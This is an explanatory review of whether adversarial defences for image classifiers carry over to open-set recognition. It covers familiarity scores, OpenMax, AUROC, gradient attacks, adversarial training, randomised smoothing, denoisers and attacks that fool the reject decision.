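# Do adversarial defences built for a fixed set of classes carry over to open-set recognition?

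## What is open-set recognition, and what does an adversarial defence normally assume?

Open-set recognition is the task of classifying images when some of them may come from classes absent from the training data. The system has to name the class of an image when it is one from the training data, and detect when it is not. An adversarial defence keeps a classifier's answer correct after somebody has altered the image too slightly for a person to notice. The two fields developed largely separately. Most defences assume that every test image belongs to a training class, and their developers test them on such images, so the protection may not hold for images from other classes. Shao, Perera and colleagues (2020), in *Open-set Adversarial Defense*, made adversarial defence for open-set recognition a research problem of its own.

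### Known classes, unseen classes and the decision to reject

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Suppose somebody trains a classifier on the six animal classes (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse) as the known classes and holds back the four vehicle classes (airplane, automobile, ship, truck) as the unseen ones. Published tests also use six known and four unseen classes, but they average the results over several splits.

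In the closed-set setting, every test image shows one of the six animals. The network gives each animal a probability, with the six summing to one, and assigns the label with the highest probability. It does the same for a photograph of a truck, so it labels the truck as one of the animals, such as a horse or a frog. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of this failure, in which a diagnostic tool built to recognise five skin conditions may label a sixth as one of those five.

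Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, put the difference formally. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of known classes and $\mathcal{U}$ the set of unseen ones. Closed-set test labels come from $\mathcal{C}$ and open-set test labels from $\mathcal{C} \cup \mathcal{U}$. What the network computes is $p(y \mid x,\, y \in \mathcal{C})$, the probability of each label given the image and given that the image belongs to a known class at all. The second condition is the closed-set assumption, written out. An open-set system therefore needs another output, a familiarity score $S(x)$ that is high when the image looks like some known class, together with a threshold $\theta$:

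$$\hat{y}(x) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_{k \in \mathcal{C}}\, p(k \mid x,\, y \in \mathcal{C}) & \text{if } S(x) \ge \theta \\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is the rejection form of open-set recognition. Besides ordinary errors such as mistaking a cat for a dog, the system can accept the truck as an animal (false familiarity) or reject a real horse as unknown (false novelty). Raising the threshold makes false familiarity rarer and false novelty more common.

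Image retrieval research uses "open-set" in a different sense. In *Fine-grained Image Retrieval via Dual-Vision Adaptation* (2025), it means that the bird species or car models in the test data never appeared in training, and the paper measures success by how often the best match shows the same subcategory as the query. An equivalent test on CIFAR-10 would take a network trained on the six animal classes, compute its feature for a truck photograph (the vector just before the final classification layer), and look for the nearest features among other vehicle photographs. The search succeeds if it finds another truck. The system doesn't reject any images or use the animal labels at test time.

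Face recognition often combines the two. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The system stores one prototype vector for each enrolled person, compares a new face with all of them by cosine similarity, and accepts the best match if the similarity passes a threshold. Here "known" means enrolled in the gallery. Enrolment takes only a prototype, so a known person need not have been one of the training classes.

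Out-of-distribution detection is related to open-set recognition but broader, because it covers any departure from the training data, including changes that leave the class the same. A badly blurred cat and a photograph of a house number are both outside the training distribution of the animal classifier, but the cat is still a cat. Researchers call the blur a covariate shift and the arrival of a new class a semantic shift. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) states that open-set tests typically split one dataset into known and unseen classes to keep covariate shift small. When the unseen images come from another dataset, a detector may be reacting to camera, resolution or background, so a good result is weaker evidence that it can recognise new classes.

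### Familiarity scores

The simplest scores reuse numbers that the classifier already computes. Write $\phi(x)$ for the feature of image $x$. The last layer turns it into one raw score, or logit, per known class, $z_k(x) = w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j(x)}}.$$

The maximum softmax probability is $S(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$. The maximum logit score, $S(x) = \max_k z_k(x)$, skips the normalisation. The two differ because softmax discards the overall level of the logits. For example, images with logits (8, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2) and (6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) both have a maximum softmax probability of about 0.99, but their maximum logits are 8 and 6. Vaze and colleagues argued for the logit because images of unseen classes tend to have shorter feature vectors, and softmax removes much of the information about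 that length.

A different approach measures distance. Let $\mu_k$ be the average feature of the training images of class $k$. Then

$$S(x) = -\min_k \lVert \phi(x) - \mu_k \rVert$$

is high when the image lies near the centre of some known class. The cosine comparison in face recognition is a relative of this score. None of the three needs to know the true label of the test image, but all of them inherit the list of known classes, through the weights $w_k$ or the means $\mu_k$.

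### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced OpenMax, which replaces the softmax step of a trained network and combines logits with distances. OpenMax appears often in work on attacks.

The preparation goes class by class. For the class "horse", OpenMax takes the training images that the network classified correctly and averages their activation vectors to get a mean $\mu_k$. (In the original these vectors are the per-class scores that feed the softmax; later versions use other layers.) It then measures how far each of those images lies from the mean, keeps only the largest distances, 20 of them in the main experiments, and fits a Weibull distribution to them. Statisticians use this family of curves for extreme values. The fitted curve

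$$F_k(d) = 1 - \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{d - \tau_k}{\lambda_k}\right)^{\kappa_k}\right]$$

gives a number near 0 for a distance that is ordinary among horses and near 1 for a distance that would be extreme even for an odd-looking horse. The parameters $\tau_k$, $\lambda_k$ and $\kappa_k$ set the curve's position, scale and shape.

At test time OpenMax sorts the logits and revises the top $\alpha$ of them. The class at rank $i$ keeps the fraction

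$$\omega_k = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\, F_k(d_k)$$

of its logit, where $d_k$ is the image's distance from that class's mean. Whatever the known classes lose goes to an extra class numbered 0, "unknown", whose logit is $\sum_k z_k (1 - \omega_k)$. A softmax over all the logits, old and new, gives the final probabilities, and the system rejects the image if class 0 wins or if the winning probability is too low. (The formula in the paper prints the bare exponential where $F_k$ stands here. The paper's text names the Weibull cumulative distribution, and only that reading moves more mass for more distant images.)

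In an invented example, suppose the truck gets logits of 9 for horse, 6 for deer, 3 for dog and 0 for the rest, which softmax turns into a 95% probability of "horse". Suppose also that $\alpha = 3$ and the truck is far from the horse and deer means, with $F_k = 0.9$ for each. The horse logit falls by 60% to 3.6, the deer logit falls by 30% to 4.2, and the "unknown" class receives the 7.2 removed from them. After the new softmax, "unknown" has a probability of about 91%.

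Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, adding images from 360 discarded categories and synthetic "fooling" images. OpenMax beat a well-chosen threshold on the softmax probability by about 4.3% on a combined measure of precision and recall. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) credit it as the foundational method for deep networks but judge that it never did much better than a good closed-set classifier.

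### Two numbers, because there are two decisions

Closed-set accuracy is the share of known-class images that get the right label. It ignores $S(x)$ altogether. The usual measure for the rejection decision is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simple reading: draw one known-class image and one unseen-class image at random, and AUROC is the probability that the known one has the higher familiarity score, with ties counting half:

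$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(S(x_{\text{known}}) > S(x_{\text{unseen}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, P\big(S(x_{\text{known}}) = S(x_{\text{unseen}})\big).$$

If three animals score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two vehicles score 0.7 and 0.3, the animal scores higher in five of the six animal-vehicle pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and the calculation doesn't use a threshold.

A classifier can score well on accuracy and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If it labels every animal correctly but gives every image the same familiarity score, it has 100% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.5. A classifier that gives every animal a higher familiarity score than every vehicle has an AUROC of 1, even if it labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat. Accuracy and AUROC tend to rise together on clean images, but an attack need not preserve that relationship.

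AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) compares scoring methods on African animal photographs. Two of them, ViM and NNGuide, have nearly equal AUROCs of 93.5% and 92.9%, but at the threshold that keeps 95% of known-class images, ViM accepts 14% of unseen-class images as known and NNGuide accepts 29%. Recent papers therefore add joint measures of classification and rejection. One is the correct classification rate, the share of known-class images that are both above the threshold and correctly labelled. Researchers plot it against the share of unseen-class images above the same threshold. Another is operational open-set accuracy, which fixes a threshold on validation data and then scores known and unseen images with equal weight.

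### How well it works on clean images

Open-set recognition methods do very well on small benchmarks but less well on larger ones. In 2021, Vaze and colleagues reached an AUROC of 93.6% with six known CIFAR-10 classes and four unseen ones, using only careful training and the maximum logit. The table gives operational open-set accuracy for two networks trained on ImageNet, from the experiments of Rabinowitz and colleagues. The unseen images are either plants from iNaturalist or images from NINCO, a set designed to avoid any overlap with ImageNet classes.

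| Score | ResNet-50, plants | ResNet-50, NINCO | Hiera-H, plants | Hiera-H, NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.705 | 0.641 | 0.796 | 0.723 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.745 | 0.675 | 0.822 | 0.744 |
| PostMax | 0.762 | 0.623 | 0.870 | 0.758 |
| COSTARR | 0.804 | 0.693 | 0.879 | 0.788 |

PostMax divides the maximum logit by the length of the feature vector. COSTARR multiplies a rescaled maximum logit by a similarity to the mean of the predicted class, computed on the features both before and after the class weights scale them. Even the best entry for NINCO gets roughly one decision in five wrong. The maximum softmax probability also beats the maximum logit in every column, contrary to the advice from 2021. PostMax is based on the observation that unseen classes produce longer feature vectors, whereas Vaze and colleagues observed that they produce shorter ones. Rabinowitz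 and colleagues think neither holds in general, and the instability of the rankings supports this view. In the wildlife comparison, PostMax has the best AUROC on the African photographs (94.2%) but falls to 80.6% on Swedish ones.

The features seem to matter more than the score computed from them. *Open Horizons* (2025) tested four scores on three networks without retraining any of them. With a ResNet-50, AUROC ranged from 48% to 65%, and a score based on distance to class means was slightly below chance. With CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, all four scores had AUROCs between 84% and 88%. Part of that advantage may not be real, because CLIP's broad training probably included many of the "unseen" classes.

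Harder tests use unseen classes that resemble the known ones. The Semantic Shift Benchmark, which Vaze and colleagues built for this purpose, includes bird species, car models and aircraft types. On birds, their maximum-logit baseline scored 88.3% on the easy unseen species and 79.3% on the hard ones. Later gains have been modest. Bahavan and colleagues adjust how strongly training pulls each image's feature towards its class, and report gains of up to 4.7% over the methods they extend. Results on the ImageNet part of the benchmark need some caution. A later audit that Rabinowitz and colleagues cite found that more than 40% of its supposedly unseen data overlaps with ImageNet's known classes, so a detector that accepts such an image as known may be right. Van den Bergh and colleagues found that, for methods that train on examples of outside classes, success on small benchmarks did not predict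 success on large ones.

### Adversarial perturbations and the place of the label

Those figures are all for unaltered images. An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$, chosen so that the network gets $x + \delta$ wrong. The most common definition of "small" limits the change to each pixel value separately, so no entry of $\delta$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. The permitted images $x + \delta$ form a box around $x$, called an $\ell_\infty$ ball.

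Tiny changes to each pixel can do so much damage because an image has so many pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed this with a linear model in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If the model has $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, shifting every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by $\varepsilon m n$. The limit on each pixel stays fixed while the total effect grows with $n$, which is 3,072 even for a small CIFAR-10 image.

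The same reasoning gives an attack on deep networks. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the training loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on image $x$ with true label $y$. (From here on $\theta$ means the weights, as it does in this literature, and no longer the rejection threshold.) If the loss is roughly linear near $x$, the change that raises it most within the box is a full step of $\varepsilon$ in every pixel, in the direction of the gradient's sign. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

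$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial perturbations of size $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to raise a convolutional network's error rate on preprocessed CIFAR-10 images to 87%. The network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%, so any familiarity score that measures confidence would rate many of these misclassified images as familiar.

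Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size $a$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + a\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside the box back to its edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at different places with very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. The evidence is experimental, and they acknowledge that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

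Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[\, \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximisation finds the permitted perturbation that gives each training image the highest loss, which PGD approximates. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted perturbations and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of labelled training data. Against the strongest attacks tested, networks trained this way kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10.

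Each of these formulas uses the true label $y$. In FGSM and PGD, $y$ sets the direction of the attack, which for a picture of a horse is away from "horse". In the min-max problem, $y$ also determines the answer that the outer step trains the network to restore. The average is taken over pairs $(x, y)$ in which $y$ is always a known class. A network that solves this problem well still labels perturbed pictures of horses "horse". With the usual cross-entropy loss, it also gives them a high maximum softmax probability, because a low loss requires a high probability for "horse".

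None of the six animal labels $y$ is correct for the truck, so the training objective has no term for it and does not limit how far a perturbation can move its familiarity score. An attacker can also ignore $y$ and target $S(x)$ directly, which is a rejection attack. But even attacks built from the classification loss harm both classification and the detection of unknown classes. When Shao and colleagues attacked an undefended network with six known CIFAR-10 classes, closed-set accuracy fell from 96.0% to 31.8%, and AUROC fell from 81.2% to 51.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

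## Which parts of a defence depend on the list of training classes?

A defence can depend on the list of known classes in three ways. Its loss compares the network's answer with a correct label, its training images all show known classes, and the network can only output a known class. Adversarial training depends on the list in all three ways. Other defences depend on it less, and randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that doesn't involve a correct label. The guarantee therefore covers a photograph of an unknown class, such as a truck, as well as one of a known class, such as a horse. But it only ensures that the predicted label stays the same, and for the truck what matters is whether the image is rejected.

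### A stable label and a stable rejection

Suppose a classifier has two known classes and represents each image as a two-dimensional feature vector. The class weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with no biases, so the two logits are the vector's coordinates. The system predicts the class with the larger logit and rejects the image if that logit is below 2.

An unseen-class image has the feature (1.5, 0.5). Its largest logit is 1.5, below the threshold of 2, so the system correctly rejects it. If the system had to give a label, it would be class 1. To change that label, an attacker has to move the feature to the line where the two logits are equal, which is $(1.5 - 0.5)/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ away. To get the image accepted, the attacker only has to raise the first coordinate by 0.5. So no shift of length 0.6 can change the label, but a shift of that length along the first coordinate moves the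 feature to (2.1, 0.5), where the system accepts the image as class 1.

The same thing can happen to a known-class image. The feature (2.3, 0.1) is 1.56 from the label boundary but 0.3 from the rejection boundary. A shift of 0.4 to (1.9, 0.1) leaves the label correct but makes the system reject the image. A defence that kept every label fixed against shifts of up to 0.7 would cover both images but would not prevent either error.

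A rejection can also be stable when the label isn't. An unseen-class feature at (0.5, 0.4) is only 0.07 from the label boundary but 1.5 from the acceptance region. An attacker can easily switch its label to class 2, but the system will still reject the image.

Whether an accepted image is closer to rejection or to a change of label depends on the familiarity score. If the score is the maximum softmax probability and the threshold is above one half, rejection is always closer. Before the label can change, two labels must tie for first place, and neither can then have a probability above one half, so the score falls below the threshold first. This holds for any number of classes.

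A trained network can also have one kind of stability without the other. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) attacked an open-set defence developed by Shao and colleagues. All ten CIFAR-10 classes were known, and the unknown images came from other datasets. A label attack reduced classification accuracy to 41.9% but left an AUROC of 81.3%. A rejection attack left accuracy at 77.7% but reduced AUROC to 54.4%, so the network still labelled most images correctly while its familiarity score separated known from unknown images little better than chance. This AUROC equals the figure they report for attacks on known-class images alone, which suggests that the damage was false novelty (known images scored as unfamiliar).

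### Adversarial training

Adversarial training relies on correct labels and gives no formal guarantee, even for known classes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, for such a defence, one can say only that a specific attack failed to find a harmful perturbation.

We can expect protection for a new photograph of a horse because training and test images come from the same distribution, so a network that withstands attacks on the training images should also withstand them on the test images. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, use this argument to explain why the protection may fail for images outside that distribution. An attacker who starts from such an image has changed the attack strategy that the network was trained to resist. The argument therefore doesn't apply to the truck.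 The same weights still process the truck, and they may well respond less to small changes in it than an undefended network's weights would, but the training procedure gives no reason to expect any particular amount of protection.

The missing label also affects the tests, because the usual attack pushes an image away from its correct label. Sehwag and colleagues therefore use only targeted attacks, which push the image towards a chosen known class. Shao and colleagues use the network's prediction as a substitute label, as does their follow-up, *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (2022).

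A substitute label can make a defence look better than it is. In the two-class example, the network predicts class 1 for the unseen feature (1.5, 0.5). An attack that shifts this feature by 0.6 straight towards the label boundary moves it to about (1.08, 0.92). The largest logit, used as the familiarity score, falls from 1.5 to 1.08, so the image becomes easier to reject. If the defence keeps the image from reaching another class, the attack may only have lowered this score. A stronger attack that moves the feature well past the boundary can raise the score again.

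### Certified defences

A certified defence proves that the prediction stays constant within some distance of an image. Randomised smoothing does this for any classifier $f$ by adding random noise to the image many times and taking a vote. With $\eta$ drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big).$$

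Let $p_A$ be the probability of the winning class under this noise, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ gives the same answer for every perturbation whose Euclidean length is less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice nobody can compute the probabilities exactly, so the method estimates them from samples and the guarantee holds with high probability.

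The theorem doesn't require $x$ to belong to a known class, and it doesn't use the correct label. Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and the base classifier calls 90% of the noisy copies of a truck "horse". The runner-up has at most 10%, so $R$ is at least 0.64, and the smoothed classifier is guaranteed to keep giving the truck this wrong label within that distance. $R$ may be small for an unfamiliar image, because the base classifier can divide the noisy copies among several animals. Certified accuracy does depend on correct labels, because it counts an image only if its label is both correct and constant within a chosen distance. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images in this sense at a distance of 0.5, but a truck could never count towards such a figure for the animal classifier, which has no correct label for it.

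Smoothing also leaves a gap between the shift needed to change an image's label and the shift needed to get it accepted. Cohen and colleagues show that for a two-class linear classifier, the certified distance equals the true distance to the label boundary. Smoothing the two-class example by adding noise to its features would therefore give the unseen image a certificate of exactly 0.71, but a shift of just over 0.5 would still get it accepted.

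Some certified defences rely more on the training classes. Sehwag and colleagues tested one that calculates an outer limit on the activations any permitted perturbation can produce, then trains the network to reduce the worst loss within that limit. This loss needs a correct label, and training improves the limit only around images of known classes. When the network was trained on handwritten digits, attacks aimed at a random class succeeded on 0.6% of digit images and 72.1% of ImageNet photographs at the same perturbation size. The guarantee still holds, because it covers only the digit images.

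Certifying the rejection requires a bound on the familiarity score. Smoothing can provide one. Take any familiarity score $h$ with values between 0 and 1, and let $\hat h(x)$ be its average over noisy copies of $x$. A result that Cohen and colleagues cite limits how fast $\Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x))$ can change, to at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. An image with $\hat h(x)$ below the rejection threshold $t$ therefore stays rejected for every perturbation shorter than

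$$\sigma\Big(\Phi^{-1}(t) - \Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x))\Big).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, a threshold of 0.8 and a smoothed score of 0.5, that distance is 0.42. Calculating it doesn't require a correct label, although $h$ may use the known classes' weights or means. The bound makes the decision stable whether or not it was right. If the unaltered truck already scores 0.9, the system accepts it and will also accept versions with small enough changes.

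Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, prove a related bound on the smoothed classifier's highest class probability, $p$. If $p > 1/2$, no perturbation shorter than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can raise it above $p + \sqrt{2/\pi}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. For $p = 0.6$ the limit is 0.80, but once $p$ exceeds about 0.66 the limit is above 1 and so rules nothing out. The certificate does not apply when $p$ is below 1/2, and Franco and colleagues give those images a score of 0. Unfamiliar images are likely to fall into this group, and a score of 0 does not limit how high an attacker could raise their scores. The "guaranteed" AUROC of 89% reported for CIFAR-10 is therefore not a guarantee for every image. The restriction to $p > 1/2$ seems avoidable, since the limit on the rate of change in their proof holds for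 any $p$.

Another approach certifies low confidence directly. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, calculate an upper bound on the network's confidence anywhere in an $\ell_\infty$ ball around an outside image, and minimise that bound during training. They obtained useful bounds even on kinds of outside images that the training data did not include. The guarantee is about rejection. Outside images have no correct label among the known classes, so the method instead requires every known class to get a low probability. It needs a supply of outside images for training.

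### Denoisers

A denoiser is meant to remove the perturbation before it affects the answer. Its loss may not use class labels. Shao and colleagues, for example, train a decoder to rebuild the clean image $x$ from the feature of its attacked version, with the squared difference between the rebuilt and clean images as the loss. This loss can be computed for an image of any class. The decoder still depends on the known classes because its training images come from them and the attacks on those images use the correct labels.

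Such a denoiser should work on an unseen class, such as trucks, if it has learned how adversarial noise differs from ordinary image content. But if it has learned what animals look like, it may redraw a truck as an animal. Shao and colleagues' reconstructions show some of both. The noise disappears from both known and unseen digits, but the unseen digits come out blurry, and one 2 looks like a 9.

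That mistake is harmless in their network because the classifier uses the feature, not the rebuilt image. They even take the poor reconstructions as a good sign, since these are consistent with the features of unseen digits lying away from those of known ones. The same mistake could be serious in a defence that cleans the image first and then classifies the result. If 9 were a known class, the denoiser would have made an unfamiliar image look familiar without any attacker.

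Denoising more lightly reduces this risk. Franco and colleagues put a diffusion model, which learns to remove Gaussian noise from images, in front of a classifier and ran it for a single step. The AUROC on unaltered images was 98.72% with or without the denoiser. They warn against repeated steps, which destroy information about the original image and leave the denoiser to fill in what is missing. The denoiser then does part of the classification, and its training images determine which classes it can generate.

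### Detectors of adversarial inputs

A detector of adversarial inputs looks for signs that somebody has altered the image. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) adds an "outlier" class to the classifier. In each training batch, two-thirds of the images are ordinary and one-third are adversarial images labelled "outlier". The paper describes this as teaching the model to put everything outside the expected distribution into the new class.

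An unaltered truck is also outside the expected distribution. If the network classifies it as an outlier, the system rejects the truck for the wrong reason. This is harmless if the system only declines to label outliers, but it is a false alarm if the system reports them as attacks. The network may equally classify the truck as a horse, because it was not trained to separate new classes from old ones.

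Other methods deliberately use one score for both tasks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018) trains several predictors and flags an image as adversarial unless they all agree, but acknowledges that it is unclear whether adversarial images count as out-of-distribution. *GIT* (2023) sorts attacked images by the attack's outcome, so an image that keeps its correct label counts as correctly classified. This rule doesn't cover an attacked image of a truck when trucks are not a training class, because the image had no correct label to keep.

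Papers on these defences often use "generalisation" to mean generalisation to new attacks. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) reports a detector that trained on FGSM images and averaged 99.8% accuracy on other gradient-based attacks. *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense* (2025) compares denoisers that each trained on a different attack. Good results in such comparisons don't show how a defence performs on new classes. The class list may not be the main weakness of detectors, however. Sehwag and colleagues evaded two detectors with attacks tailored to them, and the success rates were close to 100% both for images from known classes and for images from outside those classes.

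### Does a missing label mean missing protection?

Shao and colleagues argue briefly that existing defences assume closed-set testing and therefore fail to generalise to unseen classes. Written out in full, the argument might go like this:

1. A closed-set defence trains only on images of known classes and their correct labels.
2. An unseen-class image has no correct label among them, so no term in the training objective limits what a perturbation can do to it.
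3. If no term in the objective limits the effect of a perturbation on an image, the defence does not protect that image.
4. So a closed-set defence does not protect unseen-class images.

Premise 1 describes adversarial training well. It is only partly true of denoisers, which may need the images but not the labels, and it is irrelevant to randomised smoothing, whose guarantee doesn't come from a training objective.

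Premise 2 is true of adversarial training, but an image's absence from the training objective doesn't show that the defence will fail on it. A new photograph of a horse is absent too, and when adversarial training protects it, that is because the network generalises from the horses it has seen. We have reason to expect this for new horses because they come from the same distribution as the training horses. We have no comparable reason for trucks, a class the network wasn't trained on, so we can't be confident in advance that the protection will extend to them.

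The argument fails at premise 3, because a defence can protect images for which it offers no guarantee. Training on animals, for example, changes weights that also process trucks. Results also vary too much for a flat "no". In tests by Sehwag and colleagues on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, some images from outside the training classes were several times easier to attack than known-class images, while handwritten digits were harder.

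Azizmalayeri and colleagues also doubt adversarial training because it lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and accuracy matters for detecting images from unknown classes. This may be right, but the drawback would exist even if every image belonged to a training class.

The more promising reply to premise 3 is that classes may share robust features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as a function $f$ that gives one number for each image. (In the rest of the discussion a feature is the whole vector.) In a task with labels $y = \pm 1$, the feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive, and robustly useful if

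$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

is still positive, so that the feature points to the right label on average even after the worst permitted perturbation. Both definitions contain the label, and both averages are over images from the task. But $f$ has a value for every image. A feature that measures the overall outline might separate horses from frogs and also change little when somebody perturbs a truck. One that measures the texture of fur might be steady on animals and erratic on painted metal. The definitions allow both, so the question has to be settled by experiment.

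Experiments on transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task serves as the starting point for another, support the idea that tasks can share robust features. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) reports that the feature extractors of adversarially trained networks can carry robustness to new problems without further adversarial training. According to a survey, *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), robustness in the new domain stayed similar or improved when only the last layer and the normalisation layers were retrained, but dropped sharply when more of the network was retrained. *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification* (2022) comes closer to the open-set case. Its method uses adversarial training on one set of classes, then classifies images of new classes by the nearest class average. This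 gives robustness on the new classes without generating adversarial images of them.

Only part of the protection carries over. When *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) froze the features and retrained the last layer on unaltered images, accuracy rose but robustness fell by more, so robustness depends partly on which features the last layer uses. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019) report far better robustness from a method built for learning new classes from a few examples than from robust transfer. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* that robust networks often reach higher accuracy on new tasks. This shows that their features are useful elsewhere, but the accuracy was not measured under attack.

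These transfer-learning experiments also don't test whether a network rejects unknown images. They give the new classes labels and a classifier of their own, then measure whether an attack changes the predicted labels. The truck has no label or classifier, and its familiarity score comes from the weights or means of the animal classes. Stable features therefore help only if they also separate trucks from animals. A network that gave every image the same feature would be perfectly stable but useless for rejection. Even with well-separated features, robustness depends on how far each image's score is from the threshold. In the two-class example, limiting every feature's movement to 0.4 would keep the unseen image at (1.5, 0.5) rejected, but an attacker could still push the known image at (2.3, 0.1) below the threshold.

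## How can an attacker defeat the decision to reject?

An attacker can defeat the decision to reject by moving an image's familiarity score $S(x)$ across the threshold. A false familiarity attack raises the score of an unseen-class image until the system accepts it, and a false novelty attack lowers the score of a known-class image until the system rejects it. Against an undefended network, both attacks can almost completely reverse the ranking of known and unseen images.

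*Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) provides most of the detailed evidence and distinguishes two kinds of attacker. An informed attacker knows whether each image belongs to a known class, and so raises the familiarity scores of images from unknown classes and lowers those of images from known ones. An uninformed attacker doesn't know this, and pushes every image's score in the same direction. Both attackers have the network's weights and can compute gradients.

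An attacker who alters a single image can easily be informed. Someone who photographs a truck knows what it is, and only has to know or guess that the classifier's classes are all animals. The uninformed case better fits an attacker who alters every image from a camera without looking at it.

Both attacks assume a system that rejects images. In *Open Set Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2018) attack systems that match images instead. They push the feature of the query image away from its original direction.

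### What the attacker optimises

Enevoldsen and colleagues replace the training loss in the fast gradient sign method with an objective $J$ computed from the logits $z_k$, and they tried four such objectives. The attacker takes one step up the objective to cause false familiarity, or one step down to cause false novelty.

| Objective | $J(x)$ | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | $\max_k z_k$ | both |
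| Logit norm | $\lVert z \rVert_2$ | both |
| Log softmax probability | $\log \max_k p_k$ | false familiarity |
| Sum of exponentials | $\sum_k e^{z_k}$ | false novelty |

None of them contains a correct label $y$, so an attacker can compute all four for a truck as easily as for a horse.

In these experiments, the familiarity score is the maximum logit. An attacker can raise it by raising the logit of any one class, but to lower it they have to keep the logits of all classes low. Suppose an image has logits of 5, 4.8 and 1. If the attacker lowers only the largest by 1, the maximum falls by just 0.2, because the second class's logit of 4.8 is now the largest.

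The sum of exponentials deals with this by lowering several logits at once. Its gradient with respect to each logit is $e^{z_k}$, which is about 148, 122 and 3 in the example, so the attack puts most of its weight on lowering the two largest logits and very little on the third. The sum also keeps falling as logits become negative.

The logit norm also uses the logits of several classes, but ignores their signs. If the logit with the largest absolute value is negative, a false familiarity attack may make it more negative without raising the maximum logit. Enevoldsen and colleagues report that this rarely happened.

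The log of the largest softmax probability equals the largest logit minus $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. An attacker can therefore increase this probability by lowering the other logits, but doing so doesn't change the maximum logit score.

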